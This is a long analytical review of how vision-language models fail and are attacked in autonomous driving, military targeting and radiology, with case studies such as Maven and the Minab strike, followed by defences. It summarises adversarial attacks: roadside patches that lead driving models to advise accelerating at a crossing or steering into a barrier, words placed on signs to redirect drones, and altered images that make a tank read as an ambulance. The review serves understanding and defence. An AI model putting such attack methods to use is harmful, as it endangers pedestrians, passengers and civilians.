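In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) attacked three open driving models by placing adversarial patches beside the road in CARLA, a driving simulator. In one scene, a car travelling at 30 km/h approached a pedestrian on a crossing, and a one-square-metre patch in a bus shelter's advertising panel was meant to make the model advise accelerating. In the other, a car drove along a motorway at 85 km/h with a concrete barrier on its right, and a patch on a billboard was meant to make the model advise a right turn into the barrier. The attack was black-box, and developing each patch took about 6,000 queries.

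| Model | Unsafe advice, no patch | Unsafe advice, crossing | Unsafe advice, motorway | Pedestrian mentioned, no patch | Pedestrian mentioned, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 3.8 | 73.1 | 79.2 | 92.3 | 21.2 |
| OmniDrive | 5.1 | 71.8 | 75.6 | 89.7 | 34.8 |
| LeapVAD | 6.3 | 68.4 | 81.7 | 94.6 | 48.2 |

In the crossing scene, LeapVAD gave unsafe advice in 68.4% of video frames and mentioned the pedestrian in 48.2%, though the second figure is generous because the word "crossing" alone counted as a mention. The two figures add up to more than 100%, so LeapVAD did both in at least 16.6% of frames. A safeguard that checks only whether the model mentions the pedestrian would miss the unsafe advice in those frames.

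The study measured the models' advice but did not measure collisions. It compared scenes with a patch to scenes with none, so we don't know how much an ordinary colourful advertisement would have affected the models' advice. Its claims about duration also need caution. It reports that the bad advice lasted for 6.2 to 7.8 consecutive frames, taken half a second apart, and concludes that waiting for several frames to agree would not help. But it also reports that the patches stopped working beyond about 30 metres, and a car at 85 km/h covers that distance in little more than a second, which is time for only two or three frames.

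An attacker may not know which model a car runs. In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025) tested patches made for each of the three models on the other two, in the same simulated scenes. The patches produced the unsafe advice 58% to 74% of the time on the other models, compared with 72% to 86% on the models they were made for.

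The paper's headline figure is a "transfer rate" of 73% to 91%, which is a patch's success rate on another model divided by its success rate on the model it was made for. This ratio is easy to mistake for the success rate itself, and the paper gets some of the ratios wrong. At the crossing, LeapVAD's patch succeeded 72.1% of the time on OmniDrive and 71.7% on LeapVAD, so the ratio should be 1.01, but the paper reports 0.85. The raw success rates are more useful, and they are still high. Attacks succeeded 58% to 64% of the time even when the answers of several models were combined, so a manufacturer can't rely on combining VLMs for protection.

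Patches don't always work this well. *Off the Rails* (2026) used recorded drives to test them on end-to-end planners that are not described as VLMs. One planner's score fell by at most 3.3% when the patch was in the scene, although changing the pixels directly made the same planner perform much worse.

Attacks on video can look more alarming than they are. *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali, 2026) describes an attack that alters moving objects in recorded driving videos, using other models to work out the changes. Reported success rates were 46% to 84% on one dataset and 47% to 97% on another. Of the three models tested, Dolphins, the only one built for driving, was the hardest to fool.

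The attack counted as a success if the descriptions before and after it shared less than half their words, but two accurate descriptions can easily differ that much. The paper doesn't report how much a model's wording varied when given the same unaltered video twice, so it's unclear how much of the change the attack caused. The attack also requires access to the digital video.

### Tests with real vehicles

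Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, tested an attack outside simulation. The vision-language model Dolphins controlled a test vehicle, with the instruction to go straight. The vehicle left its route in seven of ten runs under attack and in none of ten runs without one. It warned and braked within half a second in only two of those seven runs.

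The experiment used a real vehicle, but the researchers fed the noise directly into the camera input, which a stranger could not do with a poster. It is therefore better evidence of what follows a misreading than of how likely an attack is. The false reading affected the steering, and the vehicle's other safeguards usually reacted too late.

An attacker can redirect a machine with words on a sign, without access to its camera input. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, developed a method that searches for the words most likely to do this and puts them on a sign in the machine's view. They tested it on VLM-based systems for emergency drone landing, driving and aerial object tracking, and on a real robotic vehicle, and it consistently beat earlier attacks. A drone has no passenger who might notice that a sign makes no sense, and a remote operator may not have time to intervene if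 it has to land quickly.

Models can also fail at driving when nobody is trying to deceive them. For *DrivingBench* (2026), Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler connected four leading general-purpose models to a Toyota Corolla and asked them to steer it slowly round a course of cones in a car park. Each had up to three attempts. GPT-6 Astra finished on its second, and no other attempt got past the halfway point. The car could keep moving while the model was processing, so a correct decision could arrive too late. This supports Waymo's objection to using a slow model for direct control, at least for models not trained to drive. It doesn't show whether the objection applies to VLAs, which are built to produce paths quickly.

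### One misread sign

Suppose a road worker holds up the STOP side of a STOP/SLOW paddle because oncoming traffic is about to use the only open lane. In low sun, the VLM reads the sign as SLOW.

The car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, and the paddle is 60 metres ahead. Firm but comfortable braking slows a car by about 3 metres per second every second. The distance it needs is

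$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{13.9^2}{2 \times 3} \approx 32 \text{ metres}$$

That leaves 28 metres, or about two seconds, to correct the error. With emergency braking, the car would have a little over three seconds.

In the advisory design, the VLM passes on a hint that the worker is letting traffic through slowly. The world decoder combines this hint with the output of the sensor fusion encoder and proposes a path into the open lane at reduced speed. If an oncoming car is already in that lane, the lidar and radar can detect it however strong the glare is, and the validation layer should reject the path because it would lead to a collision.

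The safeguards are much weaker if the oncoming car is still hidden round a bend. The visible lane is empty, the speed is moderate and the path breaks no physical limit. The path is illegal, but the validation layer can detect that only if another part of the system has read the paddle correctly. The map won't help because the roadworks are new. Running the VLM again on a later image might help if the sun is no longer shining straight into the camera.

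In a pure end-to-end design, the network turns the images directly into a path, so the misreading may never appear as a statement that anyone could check. The word on the paddle is only one of many things that influence the path. The car may still stop because the network has learned that a worker standing in the road usually means stop, or because it detects the oncoming car. Some VLAs also write out their reasoning, but a sensible explanation doesn't prove that the path followed from it. A separate emergency braking system, if the car has one, may prevent the collision, but only once there is an obstacle to detect.

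So both designs handle a solid obstacle better than a misunderstood instruction. Waymo's design has more places where another component can override the VLM, and it keeps explicit records of objects and paths that engineers can examine afterwards. Its advantage is smallest in interpreting unusual scenes, which is what it uses the VLM for.

The opposite error can also cause problems. If the VLM reads SLOW as STOP, the car stops unnecessarily and may cause a delay. If the model reports a fire that isn't there and the car brakes hard on a motorway, the driver behind may hit it.

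### What failures on public roads have cost

The best-known driverless-car crash happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car braked but struck her. Its software then mistook the collision for a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres. The failure was in the software that tracks objects and senses collisions, and no VLM appears in the published account. Cruise also failed to report the dragging properly to regulators.

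The woman was seriously injured and reportedly received a settlement of at least $8 million. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, and the company recalled 950 cars and dismissed about a quarter of its staff. It later paid federal penalties of $1.5 million and $500,000 over its reports of the crash. At the end of 2024, General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis after spending more than $10 billion on the company. That decision had other causes, including the cost of the business and growing competition.

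An engineering review found that one of the car's cameras had captured part of the woman's legs. A VLM advising the car could help in a situation like this, because the car had already stopped and had no urgent need to move again. It would have made no difference, though, if its description of the scene had left her out.

Tesla's crash record is closer to the laboratory tests of glare. In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation into Tesla's camera-based driving software, which requires a human driver to watch the road, after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of them killed a pedestrian in Arizona in November 2023. That crash happened before Tesla widely released its end-to-end version, so it is not good evidence against that design. The agency also did not identify a VLM as the cause.

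In 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly misjudged the scene around stopped school buses, driving past while the buses' red lights were flashing and children might have been crossing. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted about 20 cases within a few months, some after Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem. No injuries were reported. In December 2025, the company filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles.

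The public description of the fault refers to Waymo's driving software in general, so it isn't clear whether the VLM played any part. Lidar would have detected the buses, and the cars generally avoided hitting anything. But they misinterpreted the scene, as in the example of the road worker's paddle, and the safeguards did not block the illegal path. Because every car in Waymo's fleet ran the same software, the mistake could happen wherever one of them met a stopped bus, whereas a human driver who misunderstands the school bus rule endangers the children on one route.

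## What can go wrong when armed forces use these models to interpret images?

Armed forces already use AI to find vehicles and people in drone and satellite images. Public accounts mostly describe object detectors combined with databases and text-based language models. The evidence on VLMs comes from research that used video-game footage, civilian satellite photographs and altered image files. Real strikes show how much harm a targeting error can do, but public accounts don't attribute those errors to a VLM.

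### What the Maven system contains

The best-documented system is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US military. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes it as one product of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017. US forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran.

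Object detectors search live drone and satellite images and draw a yellow box round each possible target. Palantir's software puts these detections on a map together with radar, intercepted signals, documents and other data. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024. A user can select a detected target, compare the weapons that could reach it and order a strike from the same screen.

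In early 2024, Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said that Maven's detection algorithms had helped identify targets for strikes in Iraq and Syria. According to Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, this was the first such public statement about individual strikes. Local reports said the strikes killed up to three civilians, and the Pentagon later acknowledged one civilian casualty.

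Maven has used Anthropic's Claude as its language model, although a dispute between the company and the Pentagon has put Claude's future there in doubt. Reports differ on what Claude does. The New York Times (2026) reported that it doesn't directly create targets but helps intelligence officers identify points of interest. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) says it scans and summarises documents. Katie Livingstone describes a larger role in Air Force Times, where Claude ranks targets by importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike.

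Claude can read images, so it is a VLM, but none of these accounts describes it examining drone or satellite images for Maven. CSIS mentions a tool that analyses documents users upload, and some of those documents presumably contain pictures. It is well documented that Maven contains a model that can read images, but only an inference that anyone uses the model to interpret surveillance images.

A model that processes no images can still pass on a visual error. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, has said that language models can take in thousands of detections and find patterns over time. If a detector repeatedly labels the same bus as a missile launcher, the language model receives several reports of a missile launcher without the images, and might treat the repetition as confirmation.

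### How often the detectors are right

According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven identified objects with about 60% accuracy, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. Air Force Times repeated these figures in March 2026, but they are for detectors that are now at least two years old and are not VLMs.

CSIS says that Maven's performance has improved dramatically since a series of exercises in 2023 and 2024. In those exercises, about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the Iraq war. That result measures productivity and doesn't show whether the detections were right.

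The 60% figure also does not separate missed targets from false identifications. Overlooking a tank is a mistake, but labelling a tractor as a tank puts a farmer at risk of attack. A commander would want separate rates for the two errors, measured on the terrain where the system will operate.

Camouflage causes many of the misses. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that makes semi-autonomous drones, told Livingstone that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because the rest are hidden. He considers it useful mainly in large offensives against uncamouflaged targets. His company leaves the final decision to strike to a human operator.

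Overconfidence is also a problem. In 2021, an experimental US Air Force targeting system was right about 25% of the time in real conditions, though its confidence score was 90%. An operator who relied on that score would have accepted about three wrong answers for every right one. Major General Daniel Simpson said the system had been trained on the wrong data.

### Small VLMs as a second check

A VLM might catch some of a detector's mistakes by looking at the whole scene. Barkley, George and Barati Farimani (2026) tested this in *Synthesizing the Kill Chain*, using models small enough to run on a drone without a network connection. They recorded 55 ten-second clips of the video game Battlefield 6 from a drone's point of view. The detector, Grounding DINO, searched each clip for a "military tank", and a VLM then examined the frame in which the detector was most confident.

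The detector flagged excavators and lorries as tanks, so one of the VLM's tasks was to reject these false alarms. The others were to classify vehicles as intact or destroyed, and as main battle tanks or lighter infantry fighting vehicles. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Rejecting false alarms (15 clips) | Intact or destroyed (40 clips) | Type of vehicle (20 clips) |
|---|---|---|---|
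| Qwen3-VL-4B | 100 | 97.5 | 85 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 100 | 95 | 90 |
| Gemma3-4B | 80 | 47.5 | 55 |
| Gemma3-12B | 93.3 | 70 | 70 |

The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they seem. All 15 clips in the first task were false alarms, so a model that always answered "not a tank" would also have scored 100%. With only 15 clips, even a model with a true error rate of 18% would get a perfect score about one time in twenty.

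As with rare findings on X-rays, a low false-alarm rate matters because few of the vehicles a drone films are tanks. Suppose a drone passes 1,000 vehicles, of which ten are tanks, and the system finds all ten but also mistakes 2% of the other 990 for tanks. It would report about 30 tanks, of which about 20 would be other vehicles. To show that the false-alarm rate is below 2%, a test would need hundreds of harmless vehicles, including buses, ambulances and farm machinery. The 15 false alarms here were military lorries, light armoured vehicles and construction equipment.

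Barkley and colleagues also chose clips in which the detector had found something. A tank the detector misses never reaches the VLM, so adding the VLM can reduce false alarms but can't recover missed targets. The VLM also received the frame with the highest detection confidence, which was probably one of the clearest. Qwen3-VL-8B often invented details in the earlier tests with unreadable badges and clocks, so its good scores here may not carry over to smoke or darkness.

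Gemma3-12B made the worst errors. It recognised every destroyed vehicle but called 12 of the 20 intact ones destroyed, often describing catastrophic damage that wasn't there. A soldier who trusted that description might drive towards a working tank. Attacking a wreck that was mistaken for an intact vehicle wastes a weapon and endangers anyone nearby.

The researchers then made the models choose a target. In each of five scenarios, a "scout" model described three objects. A "commander" model read the descriptions without seeing the images and sent a single attack drone to one of the objects. The right choice was an intact tank, and the alternatives were lorries and a wreck. Both Qwen models chose correctly every time.

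Gemma3-12B chose correctly in one of five scenarios when it relied on its own descriptions, and in all five when it read descriptions written by Qwen3-VL-8B. Its reasoning was adequate, but its own descriptions were wrong. Gemma3-4B had the opposite problem, going from two correct choices to none when it received the better descriptions. Five scenarios are too few to estimate an error rate, but the experiment is a useful example of what can go wrong in any system that passes a written description of an image to a second program. The commander could not detect that the scout had described an intact tank as a wreck.

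### Altered satellite and infrared images

Models trained specifically on satellite images can still be attacked. In *GeoThreat*, Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) altered satellite and aerial photographs so that a VLM would describe a different scene of their choosing. They had no access to the models they attacked, and changed each pixel value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. In one example, models described a residential area as car parks and cars.

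The attack succeeded 71% to 75% of the time on two models built for such images, GeoChat and TeoChat, and 73% to 88% of the time on three general-purpose open models. GPT-5-mini did somewhat better, describing the false scene 50% of the time on altered images from one collection and 71% on those from another. The test for success was the same loose one used for the attack by Nie and colleagues, so many of the false descriptions may have matched the intended scene only roughly.

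These images showed civilian land use and were only 224 pixels square. A military analyst would normally have sharper images, taken on several dates, and data from other kinds of sensor. The attacker also had to change the image file, which is hard on a closed military network. A system that accepts data from scores of outside sources gives an attacker more places to try. If the model runs on a drone, an enemy could recover a copy from a crashed aircraft and study it.

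Infrared cameras, which record heat, let armies see at night and through smoke. In *AirflowAttack*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) added the same pattern, resembling turbulent warm air, to every test image. Across five versions of CLIP, the pattern changed the chosen category for an average of 48.5% of images. It also reduced six VLMs' accuracy at classifying scenes by up to 38.2% of the original score. A drop that large would take a model from 50% accuracy to about 31%.

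Some of the VLMs also became more confident and described the added pattern as real evidence of heat, such as temperature gradients or rising air. An analyst who asked such a model to justify its answer would get a technical explanation that refers to something visible in the image, which is harder to dismiss than one that refers to an invented object.

The attack needed to change pixel values by up to 100 out of 255, much more than most of the attacks described earlier. Simpler interference of the same strength, such as stripes or sensor drift, changed CLIP's answer in 28% to 37% of images on average, so part of the attack's effect comes from the size of the change. It is also uncertain how many of the images were infrared, because Su and colleagues took them from general collections of overhead images and removed only those whose filenames or metadata indicated ordinary colour. A colour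 photograph without such a label would have remained in the set.

The same pattern can disrupt image search. When CLIP matched each image to the closest of 1,000 stored captions, the pattern changed the match for 94% to 99% of images. An analyst who searches an archive this way could receive text about the wrong place, and a language model that summarised the results would repeat the mistake. But every change of caption counted as a success in this test, including a switch between two captions that described the image equally well.

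### A tank described as an ambulance

In August 2026, researchers linked to Thales, a French defence company, published an altered image of a military tank that a VLM described as "an ambulance". To a person, the image looks the same as the original. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026) assumes that the attacker has the model's image encoder, which is realistic when an army builds on an openly published model.

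The tank is a single example, and it comes from Granite-Vision-3.2-2B, the easiest to steer of the four models tested. The success rates come from 1,000 pairs of everyday photographs. In each pair, one image was altered to imitate the other, which was unrelated. The table gives these rates for the smallest change tested, about 13 out of 255 per pixel value.

| Model | Chosen false description (%) | Any wrong description (%) |
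|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 41.2 | 99.8 |
| FastVLM-7B | 26.4 | 99.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9.2 | 93.7 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 2.0 | 93.0 |

An army can hide a tank by making the model give almost any wrong description of it, not necessarily a specific one such as "ambulance". Attacks that sought any wrong description nearly always worked, but the researchers carried them out by altering a digital file. A tank crew can change only what the tank looks like, and a tarpaulin or some branches may be cheaper and more reliable than a painted pattern.

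The system can also make the reverse error and report a protected object, such as an ambulance or a school, as a target. To cause this error on purpose, an attacker needs a targeted attack, because the false description has to name something the army wants to strike. Fewer attackers have a motive to do this, though one side might hope to provoke an atrocity and blame the other for it.

A model can mistake civilian objects for military ones even without an attacker. In the video-game test, the false alarms that Gemma3-4B accepted included construction machines it took for armoured vehicles. This error and its opposite, mistaking military vehicles for civilian ones, also affect each other. If soldiers learn that an enemy can make tanks register as ambulances, they have a reason to distrust the label "ambulance", which would put the crews of real ambulances at risk.

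### The Minab school strike

The best-documented recent case of a protected building on a target list involves old records. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission attributed the attack to the United States and counted 157 dead, including 123 children. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. A separate UN communication in July cited information that at least 168 people had died, and Iranian state media reported 182 deaths.

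The school building had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images analysed by the Washington Post (in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) show that a wall had separated the school from the base since 2015 and that the school had its own entrances by early 2016. The site had playgrounds and brightly painted walls, and the school ran a website. Just Security reports that the US Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building as a military target.

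Several people or systems could have caught the error. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military missed a note identifying one of the sites as a school, and that the intelligence agency's target databases had flaws. In July, three sources told CNN that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was badly out of date. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that these warnings were built into the platform for developing targets. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that the commanders bypassed them for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war.

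According to EconoTimes's summary of Bloomberg's interviews with people involved in the Pentagon's internal review, military records still wrongly described the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven then recommended it as one of the sites to attack on the first day. Some Central Command staff reportedly trusted Maven's recommendations too much. The system also cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role.

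Others blame people rather than AI. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they considered a common kind of human error in war. Albergotti, citing former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, reported that the base was probably on a list Central Command had compiled over decades. Human reviewers would have checked the target again in the last day or two before the strike. If they had noticed something odd, they could have asked for software to compare old and new satellite images, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

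In both accounts, the original error was in records kept by people, but the accounts differ on what happened next. If Maven only displayed an old target that officers had already decided to hit, its part was small. If officers decided that the site needed no further check because of Maven's recommendation, the system contributed to the deaths even though it processed the data as designed. The second account is later and draws on people involved in the review, but both rely on anonymous sources, some of whom may want to protect an institution or a product.

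Retired General David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. His view is compatible with either account, because a person can approve a recommendation without checking it. Some commentary goes well beyond the evidence. The headline of Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, is based on a Bloomberg report that listed overreliance on AI alongside flawed intelligence, outdated images and staff cuts.

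The Pentagon's findings could settle some of this. A preliminary inquiry in March found the United States at fault. An officer from outside Central Command then led a fuller investigation and submitted an initial report in April, but Central Command held on to it. Cohen reported that, as of early July, nobody had ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. A US official replied that the investigation was meant to replace that review. As of 23 October 2026, the Pentagon had published neither its findings nor a release date.

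The delay may itself be harmful. According to Cohen's sources, Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the people involved had told investigators, while other commanders were still launching strikes on Iran and might have learned from those accounts.

The database already labelled the Minab school a military facility, and Maven's reported recommendation matched that label. None of these accounts describes a model examining a picture of the school and identifying it as a military building, so the strike is not a demonstrated case of VLM hallucination. It is evidence of the harm a false "military facility" label can cause when no check catches it, whether a clerk, a detector or a VLM produced the label.

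Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because a closer look at the images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. Some targeting experts also hope for an automatic comparison with public maps, which needs no VLM and seems well worth having. But the commanders reportedly bypassed other automatic warnings, so another alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it.

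A VLM that compared the satellite images might have noticed the wall and the playground. But if the prompt contained the old label, the model might have repeated it, much as the VLMs in the brain-scan experiment followed false written reports. It is uncertain whether a database entry would have the same effect on how a model interprets a satellite image, but this kind of check would be safer if the model described the site before seeing the label.

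### Somalia before and after Maven

The Minab case concerns one strike, but *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) looks for a wider pattern in Somalia, where US forces began using Maven's detectors in December 2017. The analysis, by Airwars and The Intercept, compares the two years before that date with the two years after. *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises the figures.

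| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19. One of Maven's aims was to find more targets faster, so the growth in strikes is consistent with the system working as intended.

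Other changes could explain both increases. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, US forces there had needed near certainty that the target was present and that they would not harm civilians. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also began using private contractors more.

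The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI, so outsiders can't compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that didn't. The Intercept's headline for the article, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, is accurate about the order of events, but the figures don't show that AI caused the rise. Shabibi also finds no evidence for the claim that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, though the figures can't rule that out, because deaths might have risen further without it.

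According to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which Bot Mutiny cites through The Intercept, the first detectors, in 2017, were right less than 30% of the time in unfamiliar terrain and sometimes less than 10%. These figures may not apply to Somalia, because the developers had trained the detectors on drone footage from there.

A correct detection can also lead to a disputed attack. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Shabibi, citing Manson's book, recounts that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. The attack killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press.

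The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review. The detector had correctly detected a vehicle. A VLM could have added the vehicle's colour, its direction and perhaps the number of people inside, but an aerial image would rarely show whether they were fighters.

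## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Several defences reduce hallucinations or limit the damage from altered images, but they usually make something else worse. A model that invents fewer objects tends to leave out more real ones, and a filter that removes an attacker's pattern may also remove a faint line on an X-ray. Many of the best results against attacks come from tests in which the attacker ignored the defence, so these defences may work less well against a real attacker who takes them into account.

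### Contrastive decoding

If a VLM mentions a microphone only because podiums usually have one, it should mention the microphone even more readily when the picture is too noisy to make out. Contrastive decoding relies on this idea. The model processes the question twice, with the original image $x$ and with a distorted copy $x'$, and each time gives every possible next token a score $z$. The software then subtracts one set of scores from the other:

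$$s(y_t) = (1+\alpha)\, z(y_t \mid x, q, y_{<t}) - \alpha\, z(y_t \mid x', q, y_{<t})$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. As an invented example, suppose $\alpha$ is 1, "microphone" scores 3 on the original image and 4 on the noisy one, and "banner" scores 2.5 and 1. "Microphone" scores higher on the original image, but after the subtraction it has $2 \times 3 - 4 = 2$ and "banner" has $2 \times 2.5 - 1 = 4$. The software discards every token that was much less likely than the top one on the original image, to prevent absurd words from being chosen because of the subtraction.

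*Mask What Matters* (2026) credits this version, called visual contrastive decoding, to Leng and colleagues (2024). Others distort the instruction instead, or keep only the least informative parts of the image for the second pass.

Contrastive decoding raised scores on POPE, the yes/no test about objects, but probably not for the intended reason. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) called those gains highly misleading. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, then measured the correction inside the model. A useful correction would push the model away from "yes" more strongly when the object is absent. Given one false "yes" and one true "yes", visual contrastive decoding pushed harder against the false one 52.3% of the time, which is close to chance. Two other versions did so 63.9% and 69.1% of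 the time, which is better than chance, but the second of these still made false "yes" answers more likely on average.

In captions, most of the improvement came from discarding unlikely tokens, which makes the model pick its most likely token nearly every time. A developer can get the same behaviour without a second pass. When Bendre and colleagues replaced the correction with random numbers of similar size, the scores stayed the same or improved. Contrastive decoding roughly doubles the computation for each answer and seems not to be worth it, although the study tested only three versions.

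A narrower correction has done better in radiology. Models often write "no change since the previous X-ray" when they were given none, because more than 76% of the reports in one widely used training collection mention earlier exams. *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) compares a model's internal activity on reports with and without such references, then shifts the activity away from them as the model writes. On BiomedGPT, a score for invented comparisons fell from 0.237 to 0.189, and a score for naming the right findings rose from 0.224 to 0.321 out of 1. The correction adds almost no delay, and a hospital can switch it off when an earlier scan exists. But much of the problem remains, and LLaVA-Med, which is built more like most current VLMs, was harder to steer.

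### Tying statements to the image

Visual grounding means linking each statement to evidence in the picture. MAIRA-2, which Shruthi Bannur and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2024, drafts chest X-ray findings and can draw a box round the region each one refers to. The box shows a radiologist where to look, but it doesn't prove that the finding is real, since a model can draw a box round healthy lung. The boxes also don't help a radiologist spot findings that the model omits, because those have no box.

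Software can also check a VLM's statements. Woodpecker lists the objects in an answer, looks for them with an object detector and a second model, and rewrites the answer if they are missing. *Hydra* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 300 POPE questions about randomly chosen objects. Woodpecker raised the accuracy of mPLUG-Owl, a weak model, from 54% to 87.3%, but lowered LLaVA-1.5's from 90.7% to 82.7% and Qwen-VL-Chat's from 90.3% to 81%. A checker that makes more mistakes than the model it corrects will make the answers worse. The test ran Woodpecker with a different language model from the original, which may have lowered its scores.

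Another approach gives the model relevant facts instead of checking its answer against the image. Zhao, Xia and Li (*Hallucination Mitigating for Medical Report Generation*, 2026) collected 100,000 statements from existing radiology data and built a system that retrieves the ones that best match a new X-ray. They trained it with rewards for agreeing with the radiologist's report. It found 43.6% of the abnormalities in those reports, compared with 34.8% for an earlier system, but only 39.4% of the abnormalities it named were correct, compared with 45.8% for the earlier system. The combined score improved, but by this measure the new system omits less and fabricates more, even though it was meant to reduce hallucination.

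### Letting the model decline

A system can abstain, or withhold its answer, when it detects too much uncertainty. Token probabilities and stated confidence are poor measures of uncertainty, so Huang and colleagues, in their work on evidential uncertainty, use the model's internal activity just before it chooses a word. They treat each part of this activity as evidence for or against that word and convert a total amount of evidence $e$ into a degree of belief, $1 - \exp(-e)$.

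If a candidate word has evidence of 2 in favour and 1.5 against, the beliefs are 0.86 and 0.78, and their product, 0.67, measures the conflict. If the evidence were only 0.1 each way, conflict would be about 0.01, but the method would separately record high ignorance because the model would have almost no evidence. Hallucinations tended to come with high conflict, and unfamiliar kinds of image with high ignorance.

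Across four open models, conflict was 10.4% better than strong existing measures at ranking bad answers above good ones, and ignorance was 7.5% better. These gains are relative, so if an existing measure ranked 70% of pairs correctly, conflict would rank about 77% correctly. The method needs only one pass through the model, but it requires access to the model's internal activity, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't give their customers.

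The main drawback of abstention is that questions go unanswered. For example, the model that Ahmed and colleagues retrained declined to answer over a fifth of the questions that came with the correct image. In a radiology department, a doctor would have to answer those questions, which would use up some of the time the model saved. A car on a motorway is still moving when its model abstains, so it needs another system that can take over or stop the car safely.

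An attacker may also target the uncertainty signal. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) examines image changes that distort confidence scores. Changes made for one model had only a weak effect on others, which suggests the risk is lower if the attacker can't obtain the model in use.

### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training shows a model altered images as it learns. At each step, the software searches for the change that most increases the loss, then adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to reduce the loss on the altered image:

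$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}_\theta(x+\delta, q, a)\Bigr]$$

Malik and colleagues tried several forms of this on LLaVA-1.5. The table shows average accuracy on four question sets, with and without their strongest attack at 8/255, and the POPE score, which is higher when the model makes fewer errors about which objects are present.

| Image encoder | Original images (%) | Attacked images (%) | POPE score |
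|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 54.5 | 0 | 86.4 |
| FARE (CLIP, briefly retrained on attacks) | 48.5 | 14.2 | 77.1 |
| Encoder trained on attacks from the start | 51.9 | 25.9 | 83.4 |
| The same, with the rest of the VLM also trained on attacks | 49.4 | 30.2 | 84.8 |

The last version loses five points on ordinary images and gains thirty under attack, where it still answers fewer than a third of the questions correctly.

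The order of training matters. When Malik and colleagues applied adversarial training to a VLM with the standard encoder, accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 54.5% to 36.5%, and accuracy under the strong attack stayed at zero. A developer therefore has to replace a finished product's encoder to repair it this way.

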